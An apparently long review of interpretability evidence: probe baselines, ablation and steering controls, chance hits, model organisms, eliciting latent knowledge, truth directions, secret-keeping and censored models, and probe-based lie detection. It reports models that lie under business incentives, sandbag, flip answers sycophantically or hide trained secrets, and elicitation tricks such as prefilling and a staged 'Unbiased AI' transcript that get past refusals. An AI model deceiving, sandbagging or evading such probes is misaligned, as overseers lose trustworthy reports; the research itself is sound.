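Even when a probe detects the right property, the activations may add nothing to what anyone could learn from the transcript. Researchers check this by giving the same task to a classifier that receives only the text.

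*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.816 for its chosen probe. Random probes scored 0.517, a classifier based on prompt length 0.584, and one based on the number of special characters 0.598. The paper concludes that the probe learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness, not spurious correlations. These baselines are too weak to support that conclusion, because length and special characters leave out most of what distinguishes a test prompt, including its vocabulary. A classifier that counts how often each word appears, or a language model given the prompt to classify, would be a stronger baseline.

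The J-lens has been tested this way, though only in a forum comment under Nanda's review. The commenter fixed the analysis plan in advance, then ran a published lens for Qwen2.5-7B on a model known to follow hints without admitting it. On held-out data the lens scored 0.746 and a classifier using only word frequencies scored 0.690. The gap was smaller than the margin the commenter had set beforehand, so the test did not show that the lens was better than counting words. In a control that removed the hints but kept the labels from the hinted versions, the lens scored 0.591, so it found little that wasn't there. The comment describes this score as chance, although the stated uncertainty range, 0.532 to 0.659, lies entirely above 0.5.

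If a text classifier does as well as a method that reads the model's activations, someone who wants a monitor can just use the classifier. Someone who wants to know what the model represents learns less from the tie, because the same information can be in both the text and the activations. The clearest cases are those where the text can't contain the answer, as with the invented biographies that Karvonen and colleagues used to test activation oracles.

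### The information may be present but unused

Researchers often ablate a probe's direction to test whether the model uses the information the probe reads. They take a large drop in accuracy as a sign that it does and no drop as a sign that it doesn't. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, argues that neither conclusion follows, because the information usually remains after the ablation.

In Jiang's example, a model stores a fact y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second copy. If later layers use the first copy, the model's accuracy collapses even though y is still present. If they use the second, accuracy doesn't change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model never needed y.

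To check for this, Jiang trained a new probe after each ablation. The models were small and performed tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets were nested, or whether a string of ones and zeros contained an odd number of ones. After Jiang removed one direction, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On the bracket task, ablation reduced a transformer's accuracy by close to a third, but a new probe could still read as much as before.

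The alternative is to keep training probes and removing their directions until no linear probe does better than chance. Removing many directions can damage a model whatever they represent, so Jiang compared the result with removing the same number of random ones. In two small pretrained models, removing the probes' directions reduced relative accuracy by 71 and 89 percent, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 3 percent. One of these models had lost only 0.02 percent when Jiang ablated a single direction, so that test would have suggested that the model didn't use the information.

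This test is also limited because information that only a nonlinear probe can read would survive it. The directions it removes may also carry unrelated information that the model needs, and random directions are an imperfect control for that because many of them carry very little information. Jiang partly addressed this in the single-direction tests by choosing random directions along which activations varied about as much as along the probe's direction. Removing these never reduced accuracy by more than 0.4 percent in relative terms.

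### Steering may break the model or change only its words

A change in output after steering may have nothing to do with the concept the direction supposedly represents. The usual control, a random vector of the same length, can be too weak. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, point out that in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector may lie mostly in directions that later layers ignore. Their control was instead the difference between a model's activations at two random tokens from ordinary chats. This vector has no meaning for the experiment, but it probably lies in the part of the space that the model uses.

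Researchers also need to check that the steered model still works. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt implying that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even number. They then edited the natural language autoencoder's explanation to say that even numbers were penalized, turned the edit into a steering vector and added it at one token of the prompt. This increased the share of odd answers more than a random vector did, and the model still always answered with a number.

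The edit replaced "reward" with "penalty" and the output changed from even to odd, so the edit didn't simply insert the desired answer. The same researchers' experiment on rhyme was less able to rule this out. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation, and the model then ended its couplet with "mouse" or "house", but steering may just have made the word "mouse" more likely everywhere. Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the verses were strange, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

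If a researcher ablates the directions for "fake" and "test" and the model stops writing that it is being tested, it may still suspect a test but be unable to use those words. Nanda raised this possibility in his review. One control is to ban those words from the model's output without changing its activations. If that has the same effect on its behaviour, the ablation is no evidence about what the model suspected.

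The timing of an effect can also help. In *Verbalizable Representations*, researchers injected the J-lens direction for "lightning" while Sonnet 4.5 was reading the user's message. The model named lightning when it reported an injected thought, but not earlier in its reply. A general push towards saying "lightning" would probably have made the word appear sooner.

### Chance hits in an exploratory search

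In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Some regions of its brain appeared to respond, because the standard analysis tested many regions without correcting for those that would pass by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers studying language models can make the same mistake.

A lens readout offers many chances for luck. A model with 60 layers and a transcript of 500 tokens give 30,000 cells. Suppose a researcher looks at the top 20 words in each cell, from a vocabulary of 150,000, and has a list of 28 suspicious words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick". If the lens drew its words uniformly at random, the expected number of hits would be

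30,000 × 20 × 28 / 150,000 = 112.

With 112 hits to choose from, it would be easy to pick out a few that seem to tell a story.

In practice, readouts are far from uniform. "Fake", "Fake" with a leading space and "fakes" may be separate tokens with similar directions, so they tend to rise in the rankings together. A concept also persists across neighbouring layers and tokens, and some words rank highly almost everywhere. The topic matters too, since "test" is unremarkable in a transcript about software.

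All this can change the expected number of hits, but clustering also makes the count much more variable, even if the average stays the same. If the hits were independent, an average of 112 would have a standard deviation of about √112, or 10.6, and a transcript with 200 hits would be more than 8 standard deviations above average. If each appearance of a word instead fills a block of 20 cells, the 112 hits come from an average of 5.6 blocks, and the standard deviation is 20 × √5.6, or about 47. Then 200 hits is less than 2 standard deviations above average, which is unremarkable if the researcher has looked at many transcripts.

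Researchers have to measure the false-alarm rate on control transcripts of similar length, format and topic, because it can't be worked out from the vocabulary size. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with 50 real coding sessions. They generated explanations for 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation suggested that the model thought it was being tested. The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of explanations, just as it does when a probe checks an agent at every step. The method flagged two sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations, so the explanations reflected the topic. With only 50 sessions, the true rate of such flags could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent.

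Researchers can also leave themselves fewer choices to make after seeing the results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested lists of evaluation words alongside lists of control words, and took its range of layers from Anthropic's study instead of choosing the layers that worked best on its own labels. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) used one set of data to choose its J-lens words, then froze the list before the evaluation.

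Choosing the best layer is also a search. Heidari and colleagues asked whether prompts their probe scored as more test-like also led models to write more about being tested. For each of six models, they reported the strongest correlation at any layer. The highest was 0.188, for Qwen3-32B, but random directions given the same choice of layers reached 0.134 on that model. On four of the six models, the random directions correlated more strongly than the probe did.

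When a search covers thousands of features, a statistical correction can limit the share of false discoveries. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Each feature gets a p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if the feature had no connection with the property. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank k at which

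p(k) ≤ q × k / m,

and keeps the first k features, where q is the tolerated share of false discoveries. Without a correction, testing 10,000 unrelated features at the usual 5 percent level would produce about 500 discoveries.

The correction doesn't show that a feature's label is right. To test the label, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and revises the label if the predictions fail. One feature's first label, about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, described the topic of the examples but missed their language. After revision, the best label was informal French phrasing in discussions of technical problems.

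### Would the tool find as much in an untrained network?

Some methods produce plausible results even on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled each feature and then used the label to predict where the feature would be active. In many settings, the labels for the random copies worked about as well as those for the trained models.

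The random copies had learned no concepts, but they still gave each word the same starting vector every time, and their layers kept some of that structure. When Heap and colleagues instead gave a word a new random vector each time it appeared, the score fell to near chance. They also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in the random copies mostly responded to one token or a few. The usual score did not distinguish features for single words from features for abstract concepts.

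Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. These partly random autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing particular facts. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses. The results don't show that trained features are meaningless, because the other parts of these autoencoders did learn.

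In another test, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71 percent of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, and the fourth 43 percent. Almost all the directions they recovered were among the most common. Rare concepts, which may be what a safety researcher is looking for, are therefore especially easy to miss.

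Probes need the same control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained a probe on an untrained BERT model's activations from 300 film-review sentences, and the probe predicted better than chance whether each sentence was positive or negative. The words were still recoverable from the random activations, and many of them indicated the sentiment. A probe on a trained model should therefore be compared with a probe on a random network rather than with chance. This comparison removed some false discoveries and substantially shrank others. Researchers can also randomize a single block of layers to find where a signal arises, or use a partly trained version of the model to find when it arises.

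### Test models can be too easy to read

To find out how often a tool is right, researchers need cases with known answers. They often create these by making a model organism, which is a model fine-tuned to have a secret or a flaw. But the fine-tuning can leave traces that an ordinary model wouldn't have.

Minder and colleagues studied 33 model organisms, including some trained on false facts, bad medical advice or a secret word. They ran each one and the model it was fine-tuned from on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text, and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens. When they translated these averages into words, 20 to 80 percent of the words at the best of the five positions related to the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary".

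An AI agent with these readings and up to five prompts to the models identified the general subject of fine-tuning for 91 percent of the organisms. An agent without the readings did so for 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. Minder and colleagues take this result as a warning about the test rather than as a success for interpretability. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace of this kind.

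The researchers attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. When the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the trace with the original model's, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data but improved on ordinary text in two of three models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data also weakened the traces. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably identify the fine-tuning subject. The added text also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model, so mixing may make a model organism more realistic partly by weakening the implanted beliefs that probing is meant to find.

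### An order of evidence

A single suspicious reading is the weakest kind of evidence. It gives a researcher something to test, usually by looking at more tokens and rerunning the prompt with small changes. Repetition helps rule out random noise, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more often true. But a tool can repeat the same mistake, and a model trained to write explanations can confabulate consistently.

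Agreement between methods is better evidence than a single method's result, provided that the methods tend to make different mistakes. Suppose a property is present in 1 transcript in 20, and a detector flags 60 percent of transcripts that have it and 12 percent of those that don't. A flag raises the odds fivefold, from 1:19 to 5:19, which is a probability of 21 percent. A second flag, from an equally good detector with unrelated errors, raises it to 57 percent. If the second detector always makes the same mistakes as the first, the probability stays at 21 percent.

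Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared two methods on a case where Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool they had rigged. The tool returned 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. Explanations of the model's activations suggested that it had already worked out the answer and was relying on that. An attribution graph supported this, because a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. The two methods work quite differently, though both read the same model's activations.

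A successful prediction about an intervention is even stronger evidence, because the hypothesis could have failed. The researcher should specify what will change and what will stay the same before running the experiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that incompatible explanations can still pass the same test, because networks often have several pathways that are each enough to produce a behaviour. More specific interventions can rule out some of these explanations.

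The strongest evidence comes from blind tests with known answers. An investigator examines a model without knowing what is hidden in it, then submits a conclusion and gets a score. Unlike a single intervention, a series of these tests measures how often the whole procedure goes wrong, including the investigator's judgement about which readings to believe. For one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose an AI investigator that didn't know the published paper about the model organism. They also adjusted their automatic grader to match human judgements on 22 reports, then froze it before scoring all the runs. Traces of fine-tuning could still make the hidden flaw easier to find than a natural one.

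Flaws that nobody planted can occasionally provide a similar test. When Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the explanations suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. They suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. One success doesn't give an error rate. To estimate one from cases like this, researchers would also have to count the leads that failed.

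## Can researchers recover knowledge a model does not state?

Tests with planted answers measure how often a method is right. These methods are harder to use when nobody knows the answer, such as when checking whether a model has detected a danger that its users can't see. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

### The reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem through an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted footage people rate highest. Some of those actions might tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere.

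The obvious way to extract this information is to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal computations. People can supply correct answers only for scenarios simple enough to follow. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on these scenarios. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. For instance, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and reports whether they are inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

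The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when people would be fooled, and the training data contains no correct answers for those cases. Occasional labelling mistakes would even favour the human simulator. If labellers get 10 of 1,000 scenarios wrong, the human simulator can match all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 990.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work in the worst case. They considered richer training data and penalties meant to favour the direct translator, and gave reasons why each version they tried could still fail. A later proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds with identical footage, where the diamond is safe in one world and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so a reporter whose answers differ must be using something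 besides the footage, though its answers could still be reversed.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without human labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search or CCS, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The researchers answer a question such as "Are cats mammals?" once with "Yes" and once with "No", and record the activations for both texts, x⁺ and x⁻. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then gives each text a probability p of being true, and training minimizes the average of

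[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes uncertainty. If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. The loss would be 0.25 if both probabilities were 0.5, and 1.45 if both were 0.9. The researchers answer the question by averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives 0.85 in this example, or "Yes".

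A probe with the two probabilities reversed, 0.2 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No", would also have a loss of 0.05. CCS therefore sorts answers into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues evaluated CCS using whichever labeling of the groups was more accurate.

Averaged over five models, CCS answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. In one model, UnifiedQA, putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of its answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent, so the activations still contained right answers that were missing from the output. These prompts didn't mislead most of the other models, so their results don't show whether CCS stays accurate when a model's own answers get worse.

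### Other features fit too

CCS would find truth reliably only if few other features had the same consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the question has this consistency. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 whenever the question mentions an animal, and do the reverse otherwise. Its loss would be (1 − 1)² + 0² = 0, the lowest possible, yet it would answer "Yes" to "Are cats reptiles?"

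The proof shows that such probes satisfy the loss, but not that training would find them in real activations. In one experiment to test this, Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and trained CCS probes that were meant to learn whether each review was positive. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50 percent, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly.

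In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. This prompt was somewhat leading, since it also included a statement that everyone agrees with Alice and copies her answers. A third version described only Alice's general views, so the model had to infer her opinion of each text. Almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the texts where it mattered.

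Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have similar trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what it represents someone else as knowing. A probe that reports Alice's opinion makes much the same mistake as the human simulator.

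### Does one truth direction fit all statements?

Labels at least force a probe to follow truth on its training examples. Marks and Tegmark found truth directions that transferred across topics and sentence structures. However, in *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested another group's probes on negated versions of the statements, and the probes failed.

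In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements like "The city of Paris is in France." At layers 4 to 10, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind, but their AUROC was about 0 on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia," meaning they ranked nearly all the false statements above the true ones. A probe that detected only whether the city and country belong together would produce this result. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same statements worked on both kinds.

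Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation in activations lay along a direction that reverses under negation and how much lay along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the shares were about 38 and 10 percent, respectively. They were equal by layer 12, and after that the direction that doesn't reverse accounted for more of the variation. Levinstein and Herrmann's objection is therefore more serious for some layers than others. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success on negated statements also depends more on the model than on the type of probe, although it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

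Probes have more trouble with statements that take some working out. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country, then tested it on claims about five cities. Its AUROC was 0.57, while a probe trained on five-city claims reached 0.82, so the activations contained information that the first probe missed. When sums with three operations followed the question "Is the following correct?", even a probe trained on such sums reached only 0.59. The researchers didn't check whether the models could do the sums, so there may have been little knowledge to find.

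Adding that question to the prompt also made the truth direction for simple facts almost perpendicular to the original one. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found nearly perpendicular directions for different tasks and took this as evidence against a universal truth direction. However, probes with very different directions can still rank activations identically. Suppose each activation has two numbers and only the first varies. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) point in largely opposite ways, with a cosine of −0.8, but they produce the same ranking because the second number never changes.

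*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by giving more weight to the directions in which activations vary most. The corrected similarity explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56 percent for ordinary cosine similarity. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics.

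The probes failed on sycophancy, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In these examples, the model first answered a science or maths question one way, then switched to a different answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. This test is close to the ELK problem because the first answer is evidence that the model had the information it later contradicted. Chat training partly caused the failure. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base model and 0.62 after chat training.

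A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist alongside narrower ones. But this probe was trained on labelled examples of sycophancy, and people lack such labels in the hard cases. The model may also make little use of the general direction. Steering along it slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along the narrower directions increased it.

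### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can give a model a secret themselves, so that they know the correct answer when they try to recover it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to keep a secret. The first, based on Gemma 2 9B, gives hints about a word such as "gold" but never states it. The word doesn't appear in the training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give. The second, also based on Gemma, answers as if the user were a woman, or in another version a man, but denies having any information about the user's gender. The third, based on Llama 3.3 70B, receives an encoded instruction such as "reply in Polish" and follows it without revealing it.

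All three models used their secrets on other tasks about as well as the original models did when the researchers put the secret in the prompt, so the secrets count as latent knowledge in the sense used here. For the word and gender models, the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat data to avoid the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves. They had not done this in an earlier draft, where methods that read activations looked unrealistically good.

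The researchers then gave a smaller AI auditor the output of various tools and had it guess the secret. White-box tools, such as the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, used the model's activations, while black-box tools used only text. The most effective black-box tool was prefilling, in which the researcher writes the start of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. A variant has the model complete the user's next message, because it may have learned to keep the secret only when it speaks as the assistant.

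When the auditor had only the model's replies to direct demands for the secret, prefilling methods succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for gender and the side constraint. White-box tools helped less. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse to name a word without retrieving it, so its activations may not contain the word. It makes more sense to take readings while the model is doing something that requires the secret. On ordinary prompts of that kind, white-box tools improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The same readings from the original models, which had no secret, barely helped.

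Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles, the models trained to answer questions about activations, on the same secrets. The oracle named the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier white-box method, and found the side constraint 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent. It also beat the earlier white-box methods on gender, and it outperformed the best black-box method on two of the three secrets. The exception was presumably the side constraint, where prefilling had done very well. The oracle needed a single question, while the earlier methods used pipelines of up to four steps adapted to each secret. But the researchers had written two questions for each secret and kept the one that worked better on validation prompts.

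Facts added by fine-tuning, such as the invented biographies described earlier, were harder for oracles to recover. Even probes trained with labels got only 25 percent right on a similar dataset. Oracles were better at identifying the broad subject of the fine-tuning. When given the difference in activations between a fine-tuned model and the original, they helped an auditor recognize topics such as risky financial advice about as well as an existing method did.

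### Censored models

These secrets all come from short, narrow fine-tuning, and a model may hide information differently if it learned to do so in ordinary training. The forum post *The CCP accidentally made great model organisms* proposes using Chinese open models as natural test cases. These models often refuse to discuss politically sensitive subjects or give false accounts of them, but occasionally answer correctly.

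The forum post describes an investigator who knew nothing about the religious movement Falun Gong and questioned Qwen3 30B about it. The model made up examples of prison sentences for fraud and incitement, and promised not to lie. He concluded that Falun Gong was a small organization whose members had faced ordinary criminal prosecutions. In fact, it had tens of millions of practitioners at its peak, and international investigations have documented mass detention, torture and deaths in custody. Refusals are easier to deal with, because an investigator can keep asking until the model answers. When a model lies, the investigator also has to work out which answers are true.

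Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested this idea on a larger scale, with 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts obtained from an uncensored model and checked with another. Over ten answers per question, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model normally revealed 26 percent of the facts. After fine-tuning on general examples of honesty, it revealed 73 percent. These examples didn't mention the censored topics, so the facts must already have been in the model. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also made answers more truthful, so part of the gain may come from weakening the censorship rather than from the honesty examples.

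Some of the methods that worked on planted secrets did badly here. Having the model complete the user's message was among the best methods on the secret-keepers, but here it made answers less honest than using no method. Sparse autoencoders provided no clear benefit. One of the most effective methods was a made-up transcript in which a "Chinese AI" refuses to answer and an "Unbiased AI" then replies. This also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. These results show that the models have the information, but not whether they treat it as true or only as what an unbiased AI would say, a problem much like the one Farquhar and colleagues warned about.

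Lie detection provides more direct evidence. When Casademunt and colleagues asked the censored models to judge their own answers as if another model had written them, they did nearly as well as an uncensored model. Asking for a confession worked less well, and the 8-billion-parameter model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Probes trained on unrelated facts also detected false answers, almost as well as the model's own judgements for the smaller model but less well for the larger one. This suggests that the models represent at least some of their censored claims as false. However, the probes had an advantage because the researchers chose the wording of the training instructions partly by how well the probes did on a separate set of censored questions. The test also excluded answers that were hard to label as true or false.

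Activation oracles are less suitable for this kind of test because an oracle for Qwen can supply the censored information itself, as the control without activations showed.

### When nobody has the answer

In all of these tests, the researchers knew the answers and used them to score the methods, and often to choose the layer, prompt or question. An investigator facing an unknown secret can tune a method only on other secrets, and the settings may not carry over. User-message completion, for example, failed on censored models.

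Success on known cases is more informative when the method was not given correct labels for the cases that matter. A direct translator and a human simulator should then give different answers, and researchers can tell which is right. Factual probes failed a test of this kind on sycophancy, while probes for censored answers passed a similar one with the help already mentioned. Even many successes wouldn't give the worst-case guarantee that Christiano and colleagues wanted, because a reporter could translate faithfully wherever researchers can check and simulate a human everywhere else.

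Researchers can also check that a model has the relevant information before calling its false statement a lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) first asks a model a neutral question about what a customer is owed, and scores only the cases the model answers correctly. This excludes honest ignorance, but the benchmark would also count a model as ignorant if it concealed the information even under neutral questioning.

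Investigators made this mistake with Kimi K2, another Chinese model. They asked it what had happened to the man who drove into a crowd in Zhuhai in November 2024, killing 35 people. According to the forum post, Kimi repeatedly answered that no information was available, and the investigators concluded that it didn't know. An AI agent later started Kimi's replies with partial sentences about the attack and the attacker, and Kimi stated that the attacker had been executed on 20 January 2025. In other conversations, Kimi had dated the attack to October and added a stabbing that never happened. Someone who didn't already know the facts could not have told from the transcripts alone which details to believe.

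Investigators can at least treat a specific claim, such as an execution date, as a lead and check it against other sources. A failure to find anything is harder to interpret. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a model is hiding a word, and the method used to search for it finds such words 21 percent of the time, as the oracle did, with no false positives. If the method finds nothing, the chance that the model is hiding a word falls only to 0.395/0.895, or 44 percent.

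## Do internal signals show that a model is deceiving?

A false statement from a model is not necessarily a lie, even if the model's activations encode the truth. Suppose a customer-service agent built on a language model tells a customer that the shop never refunds opened packages, although the written policy allows it. The model may have misread the policy. It may be playing a dishonest clerk because the user wanted to practice arguing with one. The shop may have instructed it to refuse refunds and make up a reason. Or the shop may have mentioned only that refunds cost money, and the model may have lied without being told to. The statement can be the same in all four cases, but safety researchers worry most about the last.

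### What counts as a lie?

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* compares how 18 models lie when instructed to and when they only have an incentive, across eight kinds of customer service. With only a business incentive, some models rarely made false claims, while others made them in several kinds of service. An explicit order to lie substantially raised the rate for most models. A detector's success on ordered lies is therefore weak evidence that it will catch lies a model comes up with itself.

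Researchers disagree about whether a model is lying when it says something false while playing a role. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's default belief, meaning what its ordinary assistant persona says consistently when it has no reason to lie. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat. They chose the definition for safety reasons, since the user receives the same falsehood whatever produced it. In the AISI study *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count a statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false. They warn that a model told to play a role may sincerely adopt the role's beliefs, so the two teams could give the same transcript opposite labels.

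Activations offer some help in detecting deception. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play 40 characters. The J-lens often ranked "disclaimer" and "fictional" highly at the token that opens the assistant's turn, but not when the system prompt identified the assistant as Claude. The same words also appeared in conversations where the assistant had gradually drifted out of character without being told to play a role. They therefore seem to mark a departure from the model's usual character, whether or not the user knows about it.

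### Is a probe score access to a belief?

Researchers score lie detectors against labels, and labeling a statement a "lie" assumes that the model believes something else. Cooney and colleagues develop a critique of this assumption by Smith and colleagues (2025), using the example of a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green. The model is lying if it still believes otherwise, but training may have changed its belief or taught it to produce the sentence as a reflex. A detector that does not flag the statement has failed only if the model is lying. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One model, trained to treat its user as a woman, assumed that the user was a man in 23 percent of new tasks.

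To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, a researcher needs a way to read its beliefs, which is what the detector was supposed to provide. Researchers can therefore test a detector only on lies that some method can already expose.

One reply to this critique is to expect less of the detector. Cooney and colleagues describe a "weak hope" that a detector's score will correlate with misbehaviour well enough to help an audit, even if it doesn't track belief. The critique is much weaker against this hope, but it still applies to the "strong hope" that detectors can support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95 percent confidence.

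Another reply is to look for the belief outside the suspect answers. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms that mentioned their secret in their chain of thought and denied it in their answers. When asked to translate a passage into French, one model wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending, because it took the user to be a woman. When asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. On unfamiliar tasks of this kind, the models built on the newer of two Qwen models behaved as trained 78 percent of the time. A reflex learned for one kind of question would be unlikely to produce the right French participle, so this is fairly good evidence of something like a belief, though it doesn't show that the belief was active when the model denied it.

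### The Apollo probe and its successors

Several recent detectors build on a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published in 2025. They trained it on pairs like those described earlier, in which the same unfinished statement of fact follows an honest instruction in one case and a deceptive one in the other. They left out the end to keep the probe from learning whether the statement was true, because they wanted it to capture an intention to deceive. The probe generalised to tests where models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation, with AUROCs above 0.96 according to Natarajan and colleagues.

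Apollo also reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies at a 1 percent false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the figure to 73.2 percent but does not affect the AUROCs.

Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe the same way on the smaller Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.689. It scored 0.984 in a game where the model had to convince the user of a falsehood, but 0.518 on deliberate underperformance and 0.374 on lies told under the pressure of a role. They then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and trained a probe on each. The best single probe averaged 0.721 across the datasets, and picking the best of these specialised probes for each dataset raised the average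 to 0.797.

That last figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked each best probe after seeing the results. When they split the datasets in half, the best probe on one half also came first on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance, so part of the gain is real. Even so, the best probe for lies under pressure reached only 0.697. Probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations for lies and honest answers nearly always differed in a consistent way. But it is hard to know which difference to look for before anyone has labelled the lies.

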